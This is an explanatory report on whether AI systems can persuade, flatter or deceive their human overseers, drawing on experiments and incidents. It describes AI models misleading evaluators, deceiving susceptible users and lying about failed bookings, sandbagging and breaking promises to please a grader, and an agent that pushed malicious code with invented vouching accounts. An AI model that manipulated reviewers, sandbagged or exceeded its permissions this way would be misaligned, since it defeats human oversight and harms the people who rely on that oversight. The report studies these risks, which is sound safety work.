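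Even good information about readers may add little to a system's persuasiveness. Suppose a list of facts moves every reader by 10 points, while a personal story moves half of them by 12 and the other half by 4. A system that can't tell the two groups apart should send everybody the facts. With perfect knowledge, it would send each reader the better message and move them by 11 points on average, a gain of only one. If it guesses a reader's type correctly just 60 percent of the time and acts on every guess, the average falls to 9.4, below the 10 points from sending everybody the facts. In this example, tailoring helps only if more than 75 percent of the guesses are right. More generally, tailoring helps when people differ a lot in what persuades them and the system can tell them apart, but it adds little when one strong argument works on nearly everybody.

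*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) used the task closest to a gatekeeper's. 407 people decided whether to approve a budget for a flood barrier that experts had recommended. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which gave everyone the same arguments against the experts. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and for some participants it explained things in terms of their job, studies or hobbies.

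The neutral, untailored assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth or tailoring alone reduced this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both lowered confidence about as much as the neutral, untailored one. The version hardly affected people's decisions. In every group, 54 to 60 percent of those who had first approved the budget changed their minds, compared with about a tenth of those who had first rejected it.

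The city was fictional and a mistake would have had no real consequences, so professional approvers might be harder to persuade. The tailoring was also clumsy, because the assistant said it was basing its explanation on the person's background. A system that chose different arguments for different people without saying so might be more persuasive. Still, the assistant overturned most approvals using only a few prepared arguments.

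### A hidden goal, with and without tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether psychological tactics help a system that already has a goal and some knowledge of the person. The 233 participants considered either imaginary financial situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI for at least ten turns.

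All the agents ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's personality scores. One tried to help. Another had a hidden goal. It would score 100 points if the participant chose a particular harmful option, 50 if they chose another harmful option and none if they chose the good one. Its instructions were to consider the participant's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses. A third agent had the same goal and instructions, plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

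The list of tactics added nothing to the agent's effect on decisions. In the financial situations, about 60 percent of choices shifted to a harmful option with either manipulative agent. With the helpful agent, 28 percent did according to the paper's results section, and 36 percent according to its abstract. In the emotional situations, 42 percent shifted with either manipulative agent and 13 percent with the helpful one. The tactics may even have made the agent's hidden goal easier to notice. In the financial situations, 29 percent of people who met the agent with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 percent of those who met the agent with only the goal.

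This result shows that whoever sets a system's goal needs no expertise in manipulation. It fits Google DeepMind's finding that a model which used manipulative cues more often didn't reliably change more minds. Tactics may still help, because GPT-4o presumably knew most of them already and the agent without the list was free to use them. The result also doesn't show how much knowing someone's personality helps, because every agent had the personality scores.

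### What months of memory could add

Nearly all these experiments lasted for a single conversation, but an overseer may work with one system for months while it records what she accepted and why. A short study can't show whether a small advantage adds up over hundreds of decisions, or whether the overseer notices the pattern and grows more careful. It also gives the system little chance to learn from participants' verdicts.

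In the best trial of memory so far, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the person. People felt closer to the model each day and found it more useful, but this happened just as fast with the third version. This suggests that familiarity alone could account for much of the goodwill the engineer feels after six weeks.

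Memory had some smaller effects. The rate at which people revealed personal information rose faster with the version that remembered them, which would give such a system more information to use over time. In a final task, they also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, by 0.17 standard deviations, but no more of its impossible ones. The researchers hadn't planned the test of plausible suggestions in advance, so it needs repeating, especially because bad code that reaches a reviewer usually looks plausible.

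Memory can also make the model more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Stored user profiles produced the largest increases in agreement, 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also echoed people's views more, but only when they could work out what those views were. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that systems which extract and store memories made models more sycophantic than giving them the earlier conversations did. Perhaps a stored note keeps the person's preference but loses the discussion around it. At the bank, a note that the engineer dislikes long explanations could lead the assistant to leave out a warning she would have wanted.

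### Adapting by trial and error

A system can also learn what persuades a person without understanding her. Suppose the engineer's assistant has two ways of introducing a change. One lists what it altered and what it did not test. The other opens by crediting a suggestion she made in an earlier review. The assistant tries each on 20 changes of similar quality, and she approves 12 with the plain introduction and 15 with the credit. From then on, it credits her every time. If the approval rates stay at 60 and 75 percent, she will approve 150 of the next 200 changes instead of 120.

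The assistant needs only four numbers to do this: how often it tried each introduction and how often each succeeded. It has no information about whether she approves more because she feels proud, because the message is shorter, or because it reminds her of a design she already understands.

With these approval rates and 20 tries of each introduction, the system would by chance settle on the less effective one about one time in six. With 50 tries of each, it would do so only about one time in twenty. The engineer took six weeks to complete 40 reviews. A system that pooled its results from 500 reviewers could finish the same trial in a day, though it would learn what works on reviewers in general, which might not work on her. Training on people's approval can produce the same adaptation inside the model.

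*MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version for selling car insurance. For each customer message in its training conversations, the system drafts three replies, a referee scores them, and the best goes into a library of what works on that customer and why. The system consults the library when the customer returns to renew the policy, and the underlying model never changes. The researchers tested it on 60 invented customers with up to eleven years of annual conversations, mostly written by AI. It scored better for persuasive appeal than systems that remembered only facts, but nobody has shown that it would sell more insurance to real people.

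The bank couldn't tell from approval rates alone whether its assistant had learned to explain its work more clearly or to make the engineer less careful. It would have to track faults in the approved changes after release. If the changes introduced with a compliment had more faults than the others, the compliments had been leading her to approve bad code.

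## Can training on human approval teach a system to exploit its evaluators?

The bank's assistant could learn to open with a compliment by counting the engineer's approvals. Developers train language models in a similar way before release, on a much larger scale, using raters' approval. If many raters share a weakness, such as preferring answers that agree with the user, training can give the model a habit of exploiting it, which later overseers have to deal with.

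### How votes become a habit

Developers usually train on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give higher scores to the answers people are likely to prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, while limiting how far it drifts from its original behaviour.

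Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In the most widely used kind of reward model, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Suppose a user has made a mistake, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it 55 percent of the time. The agreeing answer then scores ln(55/45), or about 0.2, higher. Call this gap *Δ*, and let *β* stand for how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse,

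odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × exp(*βΔ*).

Each unit of *β* therefore multiplies the odds by 55/45, or about 1.22. If the model agreed with 20 percent of mistakes to begin with, its odds of agreeing were one to four, and training changes them as follows:

| Training strength *β* | Odds multiplied by | Mistakes the model agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 23% |
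| 5 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 20 | 55 | 93% |

Ten rounds of training at strength 1, each starting where the last one ended, have the same effect as one round at strength 10. Nobody in this example wanted a flatterer, and each rater only slightly preferred agreement. If raters had instead preferred corrections 55 to 45, training at strength 10 would have cut agreement to about 3 percent.

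Raters who catch blatant errors don't necessarily prevent this. Suppose a tenth of the answers that agree with a mistake are obviously wrong, and raters reject those 95 percent of the time. Agreeing answers then score lower on average than corrections. But at strength 10 the model still agrees with 63 percent of mistakes, because training removes the obvious errors and makes the plausible ones more common.

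Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Generating several replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. So training on human votes rewards flattery often enough to matter, though not always.

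Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is strongest when the same person writes the question and rates the answer, though they haven't tested this. The engineer would be in that position if the assistant's supplier trained it on her verdicts.

### Making wrong answers look right

In the best-known experiment on whether such training misleads real evaluators, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to judge it. In the other, it wrote a short program, and evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The evaluators were 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or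 editors, and 10 students experienced in programming. They earned more for correct judgements.

For the reading task, the reward model learned from human judgements. Wen and colleagues had too few such judgements for the programming task, so they imitated them by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests available. They chose this method because evaluators in a pilot had checked each program with about two simple tests.

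| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from a public chatbot site | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

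On the reading task, the trained model was better at inventing convincing evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers contained fewer contradictions. Its faulty programs were harder to read, with tangled logic and fewer separate parts. Evaluators resorted to running tests, but some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The evaluators read finished answers without talking to the model, so it had little chance to win their gratitude or sympathy. Instead, it learned through training to exploit weak points in how they checked its work. This is arguably worse for the engineer than flattery, because she can discount a compliment but has no similar way to allow for code that happens to fail only where she doesn't look.

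When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, it became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behavior. The danger may also be limited, since developers can reward code for passing thorough tests. But maintainers also care about qualities that tests miss, such as whether the next engineer will understand the code.

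The models were small by today's standards and the evaluators had little time, so the exact figures won't carry over to the bank. Wen and colleagues' study is still closer to professional oversight than most of the evidence on flattery, because its evaluators were paid to find errors in work that wasn't about them.

### Picking out the susceptible few

Companies can also train on feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This feedback is free and plentiful, but users have no duty to give it carefully. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of this kind of training. They took a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training and trained it over several more rounds on feedback from simulated users.

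In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for the user but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see what the tool had done, and they tended to react badly when told of the error. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them because they rewarded it for doing so.

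Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of users in the second setting susceptible, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to encourage harm mainly in the susceptible users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It identified the susceptible users from cues in their backgrounds, even when those backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible.

This targeting made the problem hard to detect. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour. When the researchers had another model filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying and instead steered people away from booking.

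The simulated users were language models, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if some people are susceptible, but not how many are or whether the same messages would work on them.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. It can learn only what works on raters in general. That protection disappears when raters hold the conversations themselves. A code maintainer is even more exposed, because her assistant has her name and six weeks of her comments. If 2 percent of the bank's 500 reviewers were susceptible, overall figures on faults might not reveal those ten people.

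The model could give harmful advice without a plan to harm anyone. When Williams and colleagues let it write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This doesn't settle what the model was doing, because written reasoning may not reflect what actually produces an answer. But an overseer who checks the reasoning for bad intentions could find apparently kind ones.

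### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a milder version of this problem with real users. An update to GPT-4o praised people but also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's first explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its fuller account, OpenAI said the update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the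 ratings.

The account also shows how the update got past OpenAI's own overseers. Before release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, its other test results looked good, and the users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI released the update based on those users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

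The testers' instincts worked reasonably well here. The mistake was trusting user approval over the testers' doubts when user approval had also helped to train the model. A model trained to please users will tend to do well on a test of whether users are pleased, so the test provides little independent evidence that the model is good. The bank would have the same problem if it trained an assistant on the engineer's approvals and then cited her approval rate as proof of quality.

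OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when users like the model.

### What comes with a friendlier tone

Companies also deliberately train models to sound warm. This training can change what a model says as well as how it says it, so it may not be harmless, even though Cheng and colleagues found that a warm style by itself didn't change people's view of who was right in a quarrel.

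Besides their trial of agreeing chatbots, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher studied warm chatbots in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations in which the AI's replies had been rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then asked the models questions about general knowledge, common myths, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, and to almost 12 when the user mentioned feeling sad.

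Three of the models were also trained on replies rewritten in a cold, curt style. These cold versions did about as well as the originals or better, so the damage came from something about warmth, not from retraining in general. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests could miss the change.

This experiment did not use human ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and avoiding contradiction often go together in human writing, so a model that learns one also learns the other. If so, an assistant could give in to the engineer's mistaken objections just because its developer wanted it to be pleasant to work with.

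Warmth and compliance can probably be separated to some extent. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that warmth training also made models easier to talk into producing harmful material, although Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such change in their models. To address this, Cheung and Yang rewrote the user's side of the training conversations to be disagreeable and paired it with warm, calming replies, so that the model trains on examples of staying friendly with a difficult person.

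### Learning what the grader wants

A model can become sycophantic because agreeable answers scored well in training, even if it has no representation of the rater. A model that worked out what its judge wanted and acted on that would be more worrying, because it could adapt to a new judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training. The study's "grader" is the automated process that scores a model's work, not a person.

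A model that serves its developers behaves the same as one that serves its grader as long as the developers and the grader favor the same behavior. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents that said the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task and had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

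| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it learned anything from the documents. Believing that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

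The researchers also invented conflicting preferences about trivial matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training progressed, o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or leadership, though the trend was strong in some coding tasks and uncertain in others. The balance changed much less when the documents set users against leadership, which makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

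Højmark and colleagues cite related behaviour in a newer model. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

In the o3 experiment, training made the model's conduct depend more on what it believed its judge would reward. This is relevant to whether a system produces a cue because of the cue's effect, which is the hardest condition of exploitation to establish. But the judge was an automated grader, which has no social instincts, so the experiment can't show that a model would exploit them. If a system treated the engineer's approval as its reward in the same way, it would write good code where she could recognise it, and would have a reason to flatter her where that worked better. The versions of o3 in the experiment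 lacked the safety training that the released model had, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment with beliefs about a human reviewer.

### What developers and regulators look for

Several developers now test for manipulation before releasing a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to add to harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced this threshold in September 2025 and still describes it as exploratory.

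The framework treats manipulation as misuse, in which somebody uses a model against other people. A model that manipulates its own overseers fits better under a separate threshold for "stealth and situational awareness", which concerns the ability to get around basic oversight. But the framework defines that threshold by how well a model reasons about its situation, and doesn't mention persuading overseers.

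Google's latest published results on manipulation come from nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, which measured how often the model tried to manipulate people and how well it worked. The company's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), reports that the model was least effective on health, where participants chose between dietary supplements. King also warns that behaviour in these controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict what happens in the real world. The participants were making choices for themselves, such as how to invest in a simulated market, and weren't checking an AI's work for anybody else.

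The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can choose to sign, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most advanced models. This risk covers manipulation of large populations and of people who make high-stakes decisions. The engineer probably wouldn't count as one of those decision-makers, but an executive deciding whether to release a powerful model might. The code lists loss of control, which includes models evading human oversight, as a separate risk.

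Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances.

The first ban could in principle protect the bank's customers, because it also covers harm to people other than the one whose decision the system distorted. It applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. But a court might have to decide whether a habit a model learned from raters' votes counts as a "purposefully" manipulative technique. Ordinary flattery that makes a reviewer slightly less careful would probably not be banned anyway.

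Other laboratories also assess manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists it with cyberattacks and weapons among the model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of serious risk.

An outside test, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, measured how often models agree to argue for harmful positions. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so on topics that nearly everyone considers harmful, while Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor. The test measures propensity and provides little evidence about a system that causes harm while doing a permitted job. For example, the bank wants its assistant to write a courteous note with a code change.

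Neither this test nor Google's studies used overseers as subjects. Developers could fill this gap by adapting the experiment by Wen and colleagues. They could give professional maintainers code changes with known faults, written by a model before and after training on human approval, along with the messages that normally accompany such changes. If the maintainers let through more faults from the model after training, repeating the comparison without the messages would show how much of the increase came from the messages and how much from the code.

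## What do real attempts to win over gatekeepers show?

Nobody has run that experiment with professional maintainers yet. The closest evidence comes from real attempts to get something past a human gatekeeper. In two well-documented cases, people succeeded by first winning the gatekeepers' trust. An AI agent tried something similar in July 2026 and failed. The table also includes a study of simulated scams, which tested what a language model could achieve with a week of friendly conversation.

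| Case | What people were guarding | How the other side sought their trust | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2021–2024 | A program used in most Linux systems | Useful work from one account, complaints from others | Almost two and a half years | The contributor gained control and added a secret way in, which an outsider found |
| Clinton prison, 2015 | Two convicted murderers | Friendship, presents and information | Months or longer | Both men escaped |
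| Simulated romance scam | What they installed on their own phones | Attentive daily messages | Seven days | More people did what the AI asked than what a human asked |
| Mythos 5, 2026 | A small public program | Invented people who vouched for the code | About a day and a half | The maintainer refused |

### The contributor who took over XZ Utils

XZ Utils is free software for compressing data. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, unpaid and mostly alone, when someone using the name Jia Tan submitted a small improvement in October 2021, the first of many useful contributions.

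In the spring of 2022, accounts that nobody in the project knew began complaining on its mailing list. They said Collin was too slow with contributions and pressed him to bring in a new maintainer. He answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby. He added that Jia Tan had been helping him and might take on a bigger role.

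Jia Tan first published a new version of the program in March 2023, about 17 months after that first improvement. A version Jia Tan published in February 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way for its makers to get into other people's servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it a month later because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. The backdoor had reached test editions of several Linux systems, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

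Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind Jia Tan. The complaining accounts appeared, applied pressure and vanished, so they may have belonged to the same operation, but this evidence is circumstantial. Whoever ran them, their complaints gave a tired man reason to feel that he was letting his users down, and Jia Tan's help offered him a way to stop doing so.

Collin's trust was reasonable because Jia Tan's contributions, unlike an AI assistant's thanks, took skill and many months of work. But earning that trust could give someone access to a huge number of servers, so even two years of real work may have been worthwhile for a person with bad intentions.

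### Friendship and favours at Clinton prison

Richard Matt and David Sweat escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility in northern New York on 6 June 2015. The state's inspector general, Catherine Leahy Scott, published a 150-page report a year later. It drew on long interviews with Sweat, who survived the manhunt, and with prison staff and inmates, according to WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016).

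Two staff members had become close to the prisoners. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who ran the prison's tailor shop, smuggled in hacksaw blades hidden in frozen hamburger meat (Courthouse News, *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape*). The inspector general found that inadequate supervision of Mitchell had allowed "grossly inappropriate relationships" to develop (WAMC, 2016). Gene Palmer, a guard, told police that he had done favours for Matt in return for paintings and information about other prisoners' misconduct. He passed the meat on to Matt, but said he didn't know about the blades.

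Palmer's account closely resembles the Munich gift experiment. Matt gave Palmer something he valued, and Palmer repaid him with exceptions to the rules that he had no authority to grant. Matt's information about misconduct also helped Palmer do his job, so the relationship would have looked partly legitimate, even to Palmer.

Mitchell had agreed to drive the getaway car but didn't turn up. So her goodwill had limits, even after she had taken serious risks for the two men. But by then they had their tools and could get out of the building without her.

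The prison had many chances to stop them. Sweat spent 85 nights outside his cell working on the route, according to Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break* (2016), and the guards who should have counted the prisoners didn't notice. The Associated Press reported that the inspector general blamed "chronic staff complacency" and failures of basic security, as well as the employees who helped. Guards were supposed to search the bags of arriving staff, but they didn't.

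The prisoners could use friendship to get tools into the prison because the checks that didn't depend on anyone's feelings had lapsed. A bag search might have found the blades regardless of how Mitchell felt about the prisoners. Mitchell and Palmer were paid to work in a maximum-security prison with men they knew were convicted murderers, so a professional role and an obvious reason for suspicion were not enough to protect them. But they saw these men in person, day after day. An engineer who reads a coding assistant's messages has a much weaker relationship with it, and it's unclear how much of the prison case applies to her.

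### A week of friendly messages

A language model can build some of this trust through text alone, at least when people think it is human. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, the small experiment on romance scams, people trusted a model more than a human partner. In these scams, criminals befriend someone online for weeks or months before steering them into a fake investment.

The 22 people in the final sample thought the study was about how relationships form online. For seven days, they spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two partners. One was a person, and the other was a program built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o handling its memory and planning. The program waited before replying, made small typos and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. Both partners had similar invented backgrounds and followed a plan based on scammers' manuals, but they kept the conversation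 platonic.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports that 46 percent of participants (about ten people) did so for the AI and 18 percent (about four) for the human. A difference of six people is too small to estimate the AI's advantage reliably. The apps also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, and some participants may have found one more useful than the other.

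The human partners whom Prada (2026) calls scammers in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* were people from a university with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI beats professionals. It does show that trust in a machine can lead people to do what it asks, which is a stronger result than the robot's bribe produced in New Zealand.

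The AI's advantage was clearest in emotional trust and in how connected people felt to it. Its lead on reliability was smaller and could have been due to chance. One participant called it "a very good listener", which fits the Japanese finding that attention creates closeness. Another suspected the partner was an AI because its answers were so caring, and asked if it was using AI to reply. The AI said it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it.

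The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them victims of trafficking. In one operation they mapped, 87 percent of the staff found targets and built trust before senior specialists took over to get the money. Workers dropped anyone who replied rarely or kept expressing doubts, so the people who reached the last stage were unusually susceptible. A bank doesn't choose its reviewers for susceptibility, but an AI system that could influence who sees its work might.

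Recognising a deception doesn't always stop it from working. The Associated Press (2026) reports that victims of romance scams often realise they are being lied to but stay in contact long afterwards, because they suppress their suspicions or because "hope overrules logic". In Munich, too, people understood the purpose of a gift and still returned the favour.

### The AI agent that invented colleagues

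The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what attackers could do with advanced AI models. In July 2026 it gave AI agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. AISI let the agents use the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse in cyberattacks.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations (*Incident Report*, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

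In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a small public program called myNetwork would give it a way into the simulated network. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and submitted a change with hidden malicious code. Reuters (2026) reported that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who was looking for projects for his CV, noticed the code and posted a public warning.

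The agent insisted that its change was harmless and altered it to look that way. It also created a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, who claimed to have reviewed the code herself. The first account then thanked the second for "the independent verification", according to extracts that the developer Simon Willison (2026) published from AISI's technical report. At one point the agent complained, "I don't think your warning is fair", as quoted in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026).

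These messages relied on people's tendency to take others' agreement as evidence and their reluctance to accuse someone unfairly. They had some effect on Demir, who told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he then ran the code in an isolated environment and had Anthropic's Claude chatbot help him evaluate it. Both checks supported his first judgement.

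The maintainer agreed with him and rejected the change "for security reasons". The agent had also emailed the maintainer and another developer under invented names, the kind of approach that anti-phishing training teaches people to recognise. Anthropic's researchers, quoted in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026), explain that the agent was still pressing for approval when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The timeline Willison reproduces covers 34.5 hours.

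This case gives unusually direct evidence on the hardest condition for exploitation, which is that a system must produce a social cue because of its effect. According to AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning, the agent planned to post Brandt's comment a few minutes after its own reply "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Written reasoning can be a poor guide to what drives a model, but here the agent also carried out the plan. AISI says nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone.

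### What the agent believed, and how much the test explains

AISI warns against drawing broad conclusions from a few events under very specific conditions. The models were not in the form available to the public, and AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Some of the agents' instructions also contained an error that made the exercise look impossible without breaking the rules. The error does not fully explain what happened, because agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed to succeed within them.

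It is also unclear whether the agent knew that Demir and the maintainer were real. AISI's first analysis gave "a mixed picture". To investigate further, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

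Deutscher reports that in one recreation, AISI paused the model just before it submitted the malicious code and warned it of the risks. The model appeared to persuade itself that the target was simulated and went ahead. Anthropic's researchers suggest that a model can gain momentum because the notes it keeps on its own progress imply that somebody has already approved its course. Anthropic considers the episode "a serious failure of alignment", but found that its newer models began the same attack far less often in replays, according to Constantin. In October, AISI (2026) said it had worked extensively on the security and monitoring of its tests since the incident.

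Experts disagree about what the incident means. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried. He points out that agents from several companies have now taken routes nobody authorised, even though preventing this is worth billions of dollars to their developers.

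Melanie Mitchell is right that the set-up invited an attack, and AISI accepts that it never told the agents to avoid social engineering. But the exercise took place on a simulated network, and deceiving a student in Texas was not part of it. The agent treated a human's approval as another obstacle to its goal. A coding assistant at a bank also needs a reviewer's approval to reach its goal of getting its change accepted. It has much less reason to treat its work as an attack, though, so the incident shows that such behaviour is possible but does not show that ordinary assistants are likely to do the same.

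AISI also says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. AISI's own staff noticed the activity only on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Demir found the malicious change because he was looking for something to add to his CV. Anyone could read that project's code, unlike a bank's login code.

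### Patient help and short-term pressure

The people who succeeded in both human cases had been useful or pleasant for a long time, whereas the AI agent was a stranger that applied pressure for a day and a half. This suggests that gatekeepers resist pressure better than they resist a good working relationship. If so, the engineer would be at greater risk, because the assistant has been helpful for six weeks.

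But a handful of cases can't establish that, partly because they differ in so many other ways. Demir recognised the malicious code soon after he saw it, while the XZ backdoor went unnoticed for a month in software that experts were using, so how well the code was hidden may explain the different outcomes as much as how politely the attackers behaved. The XZ attack also used pressure alongside an offer of help. And the known cases would leave out any patient stranger whom a maintainer politely turned down, or whose backdoor nobody has found.

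The cases also differ in what the attackers needed from the gatekeeper. Collin never had to approve the backdoor, because by 2024 Jia Tan could publish new versions without him. At Clinton, friendship got the blades past a search that should have caught them. In both cases, the relationship helped remove a check before the decisive moment. Mythos 5, by contrast, had to persuade a maintainer to make one bad decision when he could see both the change and a public warning attached to it.

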